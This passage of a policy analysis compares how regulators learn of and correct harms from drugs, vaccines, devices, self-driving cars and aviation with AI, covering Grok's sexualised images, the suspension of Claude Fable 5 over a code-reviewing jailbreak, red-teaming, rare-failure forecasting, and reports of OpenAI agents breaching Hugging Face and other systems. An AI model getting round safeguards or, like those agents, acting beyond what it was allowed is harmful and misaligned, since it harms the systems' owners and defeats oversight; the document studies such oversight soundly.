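Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* that Vioxx may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events. They multiply the excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients in the APPROVe trial by 80 million users. The true number is probably well below that, because many people took Vioxx briefly for acute pain, while the trial's participants took it for much longer.

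Reports added little before Vioxx was withdrawn. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's collection of reports from more than 100 countries. The link between Vioxx and heart attacks did not pass their statistical threshold until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug was already off the market. The database eventually held 2,422 reports linking the two, and 93% of them concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but that people reported only after warnings had gone out.

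This probably makes the reports look worse than they were. The first report Patadia and colleagues found dates from late 2003, but *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way* finds that heart attacks and strokes made up a large proportion of the reactions reported for Vioxx from 1999 onwards. Patadia and colleagues' search terms include "acute" and "silent" myocardial infarction but not plain "myocardial infarction", which may explain the difference. Doctors sent most of the early reports. After the VIGOR results were published, the number of reports from doctors stayed level while the number from lawyers grew substantially, so the rise in the total mainly reflected publicity.

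Several teams have since asked whether medical records could have revealed the harm sooner. Doctors record prescriptions and heart attacks separately, so researchers can link the two later even if no one suspected the drug at the time.

| Evidence | Earliest sign of harm | Did officials have it then? |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals | January 2000 | No, researchers published it in 2007 |
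| VIGOR trial | June 2000 | Yes |
| Medical records from four European countries | July–September 2000 | No, researchers published it in 2018 |
| UK family doctors' records | About May 2001 | No, researchers published it in 2026 |
| APPROVe trial | September 2004 | Yes |
| World Health Organization's reports | October–December 2004 | Yes |

The European analysis by Patadia and colleagues produced a strong signal from no more than 49 heart attacks among people taking Vioxx in 2000. Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared patients' use of the drug in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' earlier use. This method detected the link within two years of the UK launch, while a comparison with other patients took three years.

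All of these researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. In 2000, a monitoring system would have had to screen thousands of combinations of drugs and illnesses, and many would have looked alarming by chance. The Boston result is the weakest, because Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) treated a month as unusual if its rate was two standard deviations above normal, and chance would produce two or three such months in the nine years they studied. The European estimate of the risk started at about 4.5 times the normal rate and settled near 2, but it did not adjust for other differences between people who did and did not take Vioxx. Patadia and colleagues add that in practice the data would have arrived six months to a year late.

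*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) reported a more realistic test, which applied one method to several drugs using old insurance claims from nine American health plans. The method detected four of five known harms after 13 to 39 months and raised no false alarms over two harmless combinations. Such records would probably not have exposed Vioxx within a few months of its launch, but they could have cast doubt on the naproxen explanation by 2001 or 2002, which might have prompted a proper trial.

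### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that clinics stop using the vaccine while the agencies investigated six reports of blood clots. The patients were women aged 18 to 48 who had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. One had died. Clinics had given more than 6.8 million doses by then.

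These were spontaneous reports, the kind that had failed with Vioxx, yet officials acted on them 45 days after authorisation, mainly because the harm was so rare. Published estimates put this type of clot at roughly 2 to 16 cases per million people a year, so 6.8 million people would have about 0.6 to 4 cases in any two weeks without a vaccine. Six cases were not far above that range. But low platelets normally make clotting less likely, and the combination is so unusual that coincidence was a poor explanation.

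American officials also knew what to look for, because on 7 April the European Medicines Agency had listed the same combination as a very rare side effect of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. Without that warning, they might well have waited for more cases. This makes the episode weaker evidence that a few reports can quickly expose an entirely new harm.

Because clinics recorded every dose, officials could immediately work out that they had about one report per million vaccinations. The early reports about Vioxx had no similar count of users. The pause improved reporting because officials used it to tell doctors how to recognise the syndrome. They also warned doctors that heparin, a usual treatment for clots, might make it worse. By 23 April, officials had confirmed 15 cases among about eight million doses, and they lifted the pause with a warning for younger women.

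For this harm, a search of medical records would have been slower than reports. The CDC's main network for monitoring vaccines through health records covers about 3% of Americans, so fewer than one of the country's 15 cases would be expected to appear in it. The main trial had given the vaccine to about 20,000 people. By the rule of three, even a trial of that size with no cases would only show that the risk was below about 1 in 6,700, and the rate among the public was about 1 in 530,000. One vaccinated man in the trial did develop such a clot, but investigators could not tell from one case whether the vaccine had caused it.

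The authorities were also in a good position to stop the vaccinations. Their announcement was only a recommendation, but the federal government had bought and distributed the doses, and clinics stopped giving them within hours. Americans could get two other vaccines instead, so a ten-day pause did relatively little harm. The FDA could not order a new label for Vioxx and had to negotiate the wording with Merck. Congress gave the agency the power to require such changes in 2007.

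### Late reports about medical devices

Doctors may choose whether to report a drug's side effects, but American law requires the makers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers must report within 30 days of learning of the event, or within five working days if the public faces an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined how well manufacturers met the 30-day deadline. For 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, it compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* said that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that total includes 685,094 with missing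 or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025) quotes the study's more careful wording, that these reports were "not demonstrably submitted" in time.

About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, were certainly late. Two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the incident. Reports about high-risk devices missed the deadline 22.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that a regulator could greatly reduce late reporting by pursuing a few companies.

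The study measures only the reporting step, so it leaves out the time before a hospital or patient notices a fault and tells the manufacturer. It also relies on manufacturers to give the starting date honestly. Even timely reports can mislead, because many omit details and companies often record a patient's death as an injury or a malfunction, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA received about 3,600 reports a day on average in this period, so an official could easily overlook a misclassified death.

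### Crashes of automated vehicles

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The order covers cars that drive themselves and cars whose driver-assistance systems control both steering and speed. Companies originally had one day after learning of a serious crash to send a first report, and ten days to update it. NHTSA extended the first deadline to five days in 2025.

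The most useful part of the order is how it defines a reportable crash. A company must report a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and something observable happened, such as a death, an air bag going off or a car hitting a pedestrian. The company doesn't have to decide whether its software was at fault, and it must report even if the system switched itself off a second before impact. Under California's AI law, by contrast, a developer must judge whether its model's deception showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

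NHTSA receives crash counts under the order but not the miles driven, so it warns against using them to compare companies.

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 exposed another weakness. A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

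Senior employees at Cruise knew by the morning after the crash that the company's car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise sent NHTSA its first report and its ten-day update on time, but neither mentioned the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that employees who met officials on 3 October had intended to rely on a video to show it. Poor internet connections interfered with the video, and nobody described the dragging aloud.

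California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw that day ended when the taxi first stopped. It obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. NHTSA opened an investigation in mid-October. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software that had made the taxi pull over. It agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and separately admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

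Officials needed only one event, because every taxi running the same software might do the same thing. Although Cruise met the federal deadlines, half of California's 22 days passed before the department learned the key fact. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because officials needed the recording. An AI regulator that receives only a description, as California did, could be misled in the same way.

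California could act quickly because Cruise needed a state permit to operate. NHTSA does not license vehicles before they go on the road, so it usually has to show that a vehicle has a defect before it can act. Government auditors have repeatedly criticised how long this takes.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general examined NHTSA's defects office in 2015, after the agency had missed a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars. The switch could cut the engine and disable the air bags, and a compensation fund eventually linked it to 124 deaths. NHTSA staff considered opening an investigation in 2007 and 2010 but did not, and General Motors recalled the cars in 2014. The auditors found that one employee did the first screening of consumer complaints and set about 90% of them aside, and that the office did not check whether manufacturers' data was complete. More reports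 from General Motors would have been of little use, because the office couldn't analyse the ones it had. A 2023 audit found that the agency still often missed its own targets for completing investigations.

### Why pilots report near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's pilots.

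The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected reports of near misses and other safety concerns since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before anyone else sees a report. The FAA may not use the reports to enforce its rules, except for accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for someone who broke a rule unintentionally and filed a report within ten days. This gives pilots a personal reason to report their mistakes promptly.

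Wei and Heim recount that the FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, compared with about 6% of drug reactions reported to a medicines regulator. These events are very different, because a pilot usually knows that the plane has hit a bird and won't be blamed for it, whereas a doctor may never suspect that a pill caused a heart attack. The 91% also includes reports from at least ten sources besides the main one, with air traffic staff alone contributing 7% of the reports.

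Aviation also shows what happens when nobody acts on near misses. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reviewed data the FAA already had. It found that between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically on 15,214 occasions. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. These near misses had been detected and reported for three years, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

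### Which lessons apply to AI

A regulator of AI services would have several advantages over a regulator of drugs. A chatbot's provider can record every conversation and the version of the model that produced it, whereas Merck did not know who swallowed a tablet or when. If a provider learns of a flaw, it can search old conversations for other cases without waiting for more reports. It can also compare two versions of a model on randomly chosen groups of users, and it can recruit as many people within minutes as the VIGOR trial had in total. Once there is a remedy, the provider can apply it everywhere, as Cruise did with its taxis.

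Other differences make the regulator's work harder with AI. Vioxx had the same composition in 2004 as in 1999, so reports from different years could be combined, whereas an AI provider may change its model every few weeks. A drug has approved uses and a stated dose, while people use a chatbot for almost anything. No authority requires trials of a general-purpose model comparable to those a drug maker must run before approval to show that its drug works and is acceptably safe. The number of people who received the vaccine was public, but AI companies usually keep their user counts private.

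AI companies' logs also have a serious gap, because they record the conversation but not what happens to the user afterwards. If a user follows bad advice and falls ill, the illness is in a hospital's records. Medical records could have exposed Vioxx because they contained both the prescriptions and the heart attacks. To study AI harms the same way, someone would have to link the company's logs to hospital records, and both are highly private. A randomised comparison of two models has the same problem. It can quickly show which model gives more dangerous answers, but not which one leads to more hospital admissions.

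Harm done by AI agents is closer to a car crash. When an agent breaks into a computer system, its log often records both what it did and what resulted. One event may be enough to reveal a flaw that every copy of the agent shares, and a regulator with access to the logs could plausibly act within weeks if the company searches them promptly. OpenAI did not do so after the Medicare intrusion.

Vioxx is the more relevant precedent for a chatbot's effects on mental health, because these harms too are common and hard to connect with the product. Regulators who rely on reports alone should expect to wait years. They could start to shorten this wait by asking hospitals to record whether patients admitted with psychosis or after self-harm had been using a chatbot, and which one. Hospitals would need to ask patients admitted for other reasons the same question for comparison, because many healthy people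 use chatbots too.

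## What a regulator can still do once it knows

What officials can do with a warning depends on how the developer released the model and on what the law lets them order.

### How far each kind of release can be undone

A hosted model is the easiest to correct. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order concerning its newly released model, Claude Fable 5, arrived at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. The company disabled the model for every customer that day. A provider can also take much smaller steps, such as adding a filter, switching off one feature or going back to the previous version.

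If other firms have built the model into their products, it disappears just as quickly, but the products take longer to repair. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that Vercel, a cloud company whose AI Gateway connects customers' software to models, suspended Fable 5 for all the gateway's users and told them it did not know whether access would return. A customer with a tested alternative could switch within minutes, but a clinic that had tested its medicine-ordering agent only with Fable 5 would have to repeat the tests with another model or order by hand. Officials can spare such customers this disruption by giving notice, but the danger continues during the notice period.

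Officials can ask the developer and download sites to remove an open-weight model, but people who already have copies can keep using them. The services through which most people reach such models are easier to control. An EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual nude images took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta that day how they were limiting the spread of "nudification" apps. Removing an app from a store makes it harder for a schoolchild to find, but does little to stop a skilled user from running a model at home.

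Open-weight models also reduce what officials gain by withdrawing a hosted model. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the most capable models overall by about three months on average. If the gap is still about that size, officials who withdraw a hosted model because it is too good at finding software flaws can expect a free model of similar general ability within months. The delay is useful if somebody repairs vulnerable software in that time. The estimate is an average across many tests, so the gap for one dangerous skill could be much longer or shorter.

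The lag matters less if the problem is a defect in one model. Suppose a chatbot encourages delusions because of how its developer trained it. A rival's open-weight model will not necessarily develop the same defect as it becomes more capable, so correcting the first chatbot could permanently end most of the harm. Before they consider withdrawing a model, officials therefore need to know whether a report describes a dangerous ability or a defect.

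### What the law lets officials order

The powers differ most in the evidence they require. Two of those in the table are only proposals.

| Power | Evidence required | Could an incident report supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission: demand information | Very little; it must state its legal basis and purpose | Yes, and it would show what to ask |
| European Commission: require mitigation of a systemic risk | A serious and substantiated concern arising from its own evaluation | It could prompt the evaluation |
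| European Commission: restrict, withdraw or recall a model | That the step is necessary and appropriate | In part |
| State attorneys general: court orders and penalties | Proof of a breach of law | In part; they also need internal records |
| Federal Trade Commission: orders against unfair or deceptive practices | Proof of deception, or of likely substantial injury | In part |
| California's proposed shutdown order | Compelling evidence that a catastrophe is imminent, or that people are at serious risk of losing control of the model | Rarely by itself |
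| FRONTIER Act's proposed emergency order | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Rarely by itself |

The European Commission has the broadest powers already in force. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including through fines. It can evaluate a model itself when a company's answers are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

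The steps the Commission's AI Office has made public so far are requests for information. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These asked the main companies about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the summer's agent incidents. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices.

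That was 108 days after OpenAI said its agents had breached Hugging Face. The Commission may have asked about the incidents earlier. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying an October Euronews report, says the earlier requests also concerned the incidents and that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The reports had therefore led to an inquiry but had not given officials a reliable count of incidents.

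Any stronger step might end up in court. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies in these cases. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties mainly concern models on the EU market, whereas the Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model. If the Act doesn't cover such tests, the Commission has the least power before release, when a model is easiest to stop.

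California cannot order a shutdown itself, so the Attorney General has to ask a court to stop a company's conduct. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the suit against OpenAI seeks a court order and civil penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state filed the suit four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the suit's central allegation, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. To prove this, the state needs records of what employees knew beforehand, which an SB 53 report does not have to include.

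The expert panel's November proposals would let the state act faster. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that a shutdown order would take effect before any court reviewed it, although the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. Jefferson Public Radio says the power is for cases where a company refuses to contain its system. Developers would also have to show that they could shut down their models.

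That last requirement revives part of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but an expert report in June 2025 omitted this requirement (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*). The legislature has not yet passed the new proposals, and the governor-elect, who supports them, does not take office until January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

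SB 53 would rarely give officials the evidence for a shutdown order, because most of the incidents it covers become reportable only after the harm is done. A report under the deception clause would come much closer, because the company would be admitting that catastrophic risk had increased, which is nearly the finding officials would need. A shutdown power would therefore give companies another reason to decide that an event did not qualify for reporting. The panel's proposal for wider reporting would help, especially if it covered near misses without requiring companies to admit increased catastrophic risk.

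The FRONTIER Act, the pending House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost a company $10 million a day. The government would have to prove its case at an expedited hearing.

The bill's wider reporting duty fits poorly with this power. Developers would have to report any loss of control, even a harmless one, but the Secretary could act only on a risk of catastrophe, on much the same scale as in California's law. The official who received the reports would not have to pass an alarming one to the Secretary. Only the independent organisations that assess the very largest developers (roughly five companies) would have to refer a danger, and they would have to do so within 72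 hours.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already use consumer protection law against deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs its benefits, so the agency can act before anyone is hurt. It can demand documents, and some of its settlements have required companies to delete algorithms developed with improperly obtained data. A confidential incident report that contradicted a company's public safety claims would be good evidence of deception, and California may share its reports with federal agencies. But the FTC usually has to win a case or negotiate a settlement before a company must change anything, and it generally can't fine a company for a first violation.

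### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network, X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature that alters photographs of real people, according to Newswav. People used it to digitally undress women and children. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

Regulators could learn of this without an incident report because Grok posted the results publicly, where victims and journalists could see them. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, says it acted on "concerning reports" about the account. Governments in India, Malaysia and the United States also began inquiries.

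Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. By a conservative estimate, 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. For comparison, one of the largest websites for faked sexual videos held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

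The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images over 11 days. The group included images of men and children, and treated any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its count may include some that the person shown did not mind. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that the group examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million and found 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls this a minimum, but it is an estimate, and random variation in the sample alone would allow for anything from about 19,000 to 28,000.

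X first restricted the feature on 8 January, by limiting image creation to paying users. By then, Grok had been making about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day for nine days. A report filed 48 hours after the surge began would still have come after roughly 400,000 of them. A report filed after 15 days, which California's law allows for the incidents it covers, would have come after the worst was over. X said in mid-January that its Grok account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

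Political pressure seems to have worked faster than any formal investigation. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026), quoting the Guardian, reports that the later restrictions followed the British prime minister's condemnation, and that Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok. Commercial interests and fear of a ban may also have influenced the company, so it isn't possible to say which government, if any, persuaded it to act.

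The first fixes were also incomplete. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok's account mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards, and the separate app and website kept producing sexual images in private. Ofcom used its formal powers to collect evidence over the following months, but in October it had still not told X whether it provisionally considered the company to be breaking the law. That month, the company stopped British users from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content in the standalone app, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

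The EU's investigation was also still open in December. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the risks of their services, but according to Vergnolle, X had not mentioned Grok in any of its three risk reports. If a company does not record an obvious risk before release, officials have little basis for asking about it until the harm is public.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

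The US government ordered limits on access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, before any harm had been shown publicly. *Fable's Return and Fallout* identifies the order as an export control directive from the Department of Commerce. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5.

US officials used a tool designed to keep technology from foreigners. Their directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need controls to establish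 their users' nationality.

Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

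If that is right, the suspension protected almost nobody, because an attacker could have used a rival's model right away. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and officials may have known more than they told the company. The letter gives too little detail for outsiders to judge.

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notice of 30 June that the department had lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access on its own platforms the next day. Anthropic's other models had stayed available, which limited the disruption. The company described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", although it had been public for only days. Its statement did not include a figure for lost revenue.

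Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair legal process based on technical facts. It also argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. The FRONTIER Act would probably have ruled out a withdrawal order on the evidence Anthropic describes, since a few minor software flaws fall far short of an imminent catastrophe. California's proposed requirement to use the least restrictive measure might have led officials to ask Anthropic to fix the jailbreak first.

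### Staff and technical access

A regulator with the power to order a company to act still has to know what action to require. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to search billions of its own runs to find further incidents. No agency could do that from outside, so even a well-staffed agency would depend on the company to search honestly and hand over the results.

The EU's AI Office has begun to build its own sources of information. Mätzler reports that the office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on others' models. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a model, including its source code, in order to evaluate it. Officials could use that access to check whether a reported fault still exists, but they would need far more people to find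 faults that nobody has reported.

California's panel would rely on licensed outside auditors, who would have access to the models and give the state unredacted findings. This could provide expertise quickly, but companies that choose and pay their own auditors have some influence over them. Auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies, according to Rif Saurous, quoted by Jefferson Public Radio. Saurous works at METR, the research organisation OpenAI hired after the Hugging Face breach. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning the evaluations itself.

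The federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, looks weakest here because it would create an office to receive incident reports but give it no money and no power to demand documents. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to investigate computer incidents and modelled on the body that investigates air crashes, also lacked subpoena power, and no law guaranteed its existence. It produced a detailed report on a breach of Microsoft's email service, but the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a breach of telephone networks.

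More staff would not solve every problem. Ofcom had formal powers and what it calls an "extensive amount" of information, and still had no provisional finding after nine months. Some of that time protects companies from a wrong decision. But a careful investigation will come too late to stop a fast-moving harm, so an agency that must stop the harm as well as prove a breach of law needs a quick temporary measure.

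### How cheap late correction is

The argument for waiting is that a regulator loses little by letting a product grow while gathering evidence, because a provider can fix a hosted model at any time, however many people use it. X's restriction of image editing supports this. It removed one feature and greatly reduced the flow of images, but the rest of Grok kept working and no business had to rebuild its products.

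But officials can be reluctant to suspend a model that many firms depend on, even when doing so is technically easy. If Fable 5 had disappeared after two years, rather than days, many more firms would probably have built products on it, and ministers would have heard from hospitals and banks as well as software developers. Competition also discourages suspension. A model typically leads in capability for seven weeks, and a 19-day suspension takes up more than a third of that time. Rivals gain from the suspension, and countries that would never have ordered one may gain too.

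Politics can also protect a company from a regulator that has the necessary powers. Vergnolle describes American pressure on the EU over its enforcement against X. Newsom presents California's proposals as a response to a federal government that leaves companies to police themselves. But that same government suspended Fable 5 with no public process. Companies can't easily predict which harms will bring an order, and the public can't rely on officials to act on the worst ones.

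The reply to the optimists is therefore stronger for complete withdrawals than for small corrections. According to devtake, the Fable 5 order was apparently the first to make a leading AI company take a public model offline, and the government lifted it within three weeks. Companies change filters and features far more readily than they withdraw models. A regulator that wants to act late without too much disruption should ask for these narrow changes first and insist that developers keep older versions ready to restore.

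Even an easy correction cannot undo harm already done. The restrictions on Grok did not delete the images people had saved, and updating a chatbot does not heal a hospital patient who took the wrong dose. A company can restart a service after a false alarm, though some of its customers may not return. How much evidence officials need before stopping a service depends on how these losses compare. They could reasonably have paused Grok's image editing after a few dozen public examples, because users would have lost an amusement for a week, while the pictures could harm their victims for years. Stopping a model that hospitals rely on can itself injure people, so officials would need much better evidence or a ready replacement.

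## How far testing before release can replace learning from use

If a developer finds a harm before release, no user is hurt and no customer has to rebuild anything, provided the test is contained. OpenAI's tests of its agents in 2026 sometimes were not. Regulators would hardly need incident reports if tests found every harm, but each kind of test stops at some point short of real harm, and what happens beyond that point can only be learned from use.

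### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do on set tasks, such as answering questions about viruses or finding flaws in a program. It doesn't show whether anyone will use the ability to do harm, or succeed if they try. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models, states that two of them, Sol and Terra, could find software vulnerabilities and produce pieces of an attack, but in tests could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by themselves. An evaluation that scored only the pieces would have overstated the danger. Evaluations can also understate it if testers don't find the instructions or tools a model needs to show what it can do.

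Red-teamers look for ways past a model's safeguards. Finding one shows that misuse is possible, but if they find none, an attacker with more time or a new idea may still succeed. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, and it planned to keep searching after release. A successful jailbreak only produces a dangerous answer. Red-teaming doesn't show how many people will try to get one, or how many of them could act on it.

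Trials with people come closer to measuring real harm. Researchers could test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work by giving two groups the same equipment and task but letting only one group use the model. A model that does well on written questions might make little difference in the laboratory, where a novice can contaminate a sample without noticing. But a trial lasts weeks and uses volunteers, while a group determined to cause harm might work for a year. Companies run much larger trials, called A/B tests, in which they give some users a new version of a product and compare their reactions with those of other users. These tests usually measure whether people like the new version rather than whether it is good for them.

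A newer method measures how often a model would answer badly in ordinary use by replaying users' past messages to it before release. It does not show what a person would do after reading the answer.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that evaluations and red-teaming test for failures that somebody anticipated, under controlled conditions. Testers who replay real messages don't have to invent the situations, but they still have to recognise a bad answer.

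### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Most tests use far fewer messages than people send after release. By the rule of three, a thousand harmless answers are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from a test of the same size in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same message may produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each message's "elicitation probability", the probability that it produces a harmful answer, instead of recording a single pass or fail. Even if every message in a test gets a safe answer, some have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones help predict how the model would respond to a larger number of messages.

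Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one message in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it roughly follows a power law:

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

The constants *C* and *k* are estimated from the ten most dangerous messages in the test. In practice, −log *Q* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the worst message in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing instructions for a poisonous gas, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Then −log *Q* (base 10) has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. It would be 2.25 at 10,000 messages, a probability of about 0.6%, and about 1.7 at 100,000 messages, a probability of about 2%. The developer could therefore forecast that the worst of 100,000 user messages would work about one time in 50, without having seen any message work.

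To check the method, the researchers had a model write many requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They compared forecasts made from small samples with the results from much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

Across a wider range of sample sizes and four models, the share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. These large ratios matter less because many of the probabilities were tiny and the absolute errors were small. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method, and a regulator would generally prefer overestimates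 to underestimates.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate quickly, but real instructions can be worded in many different ways. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 requests per substance, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. Their forecasts of whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

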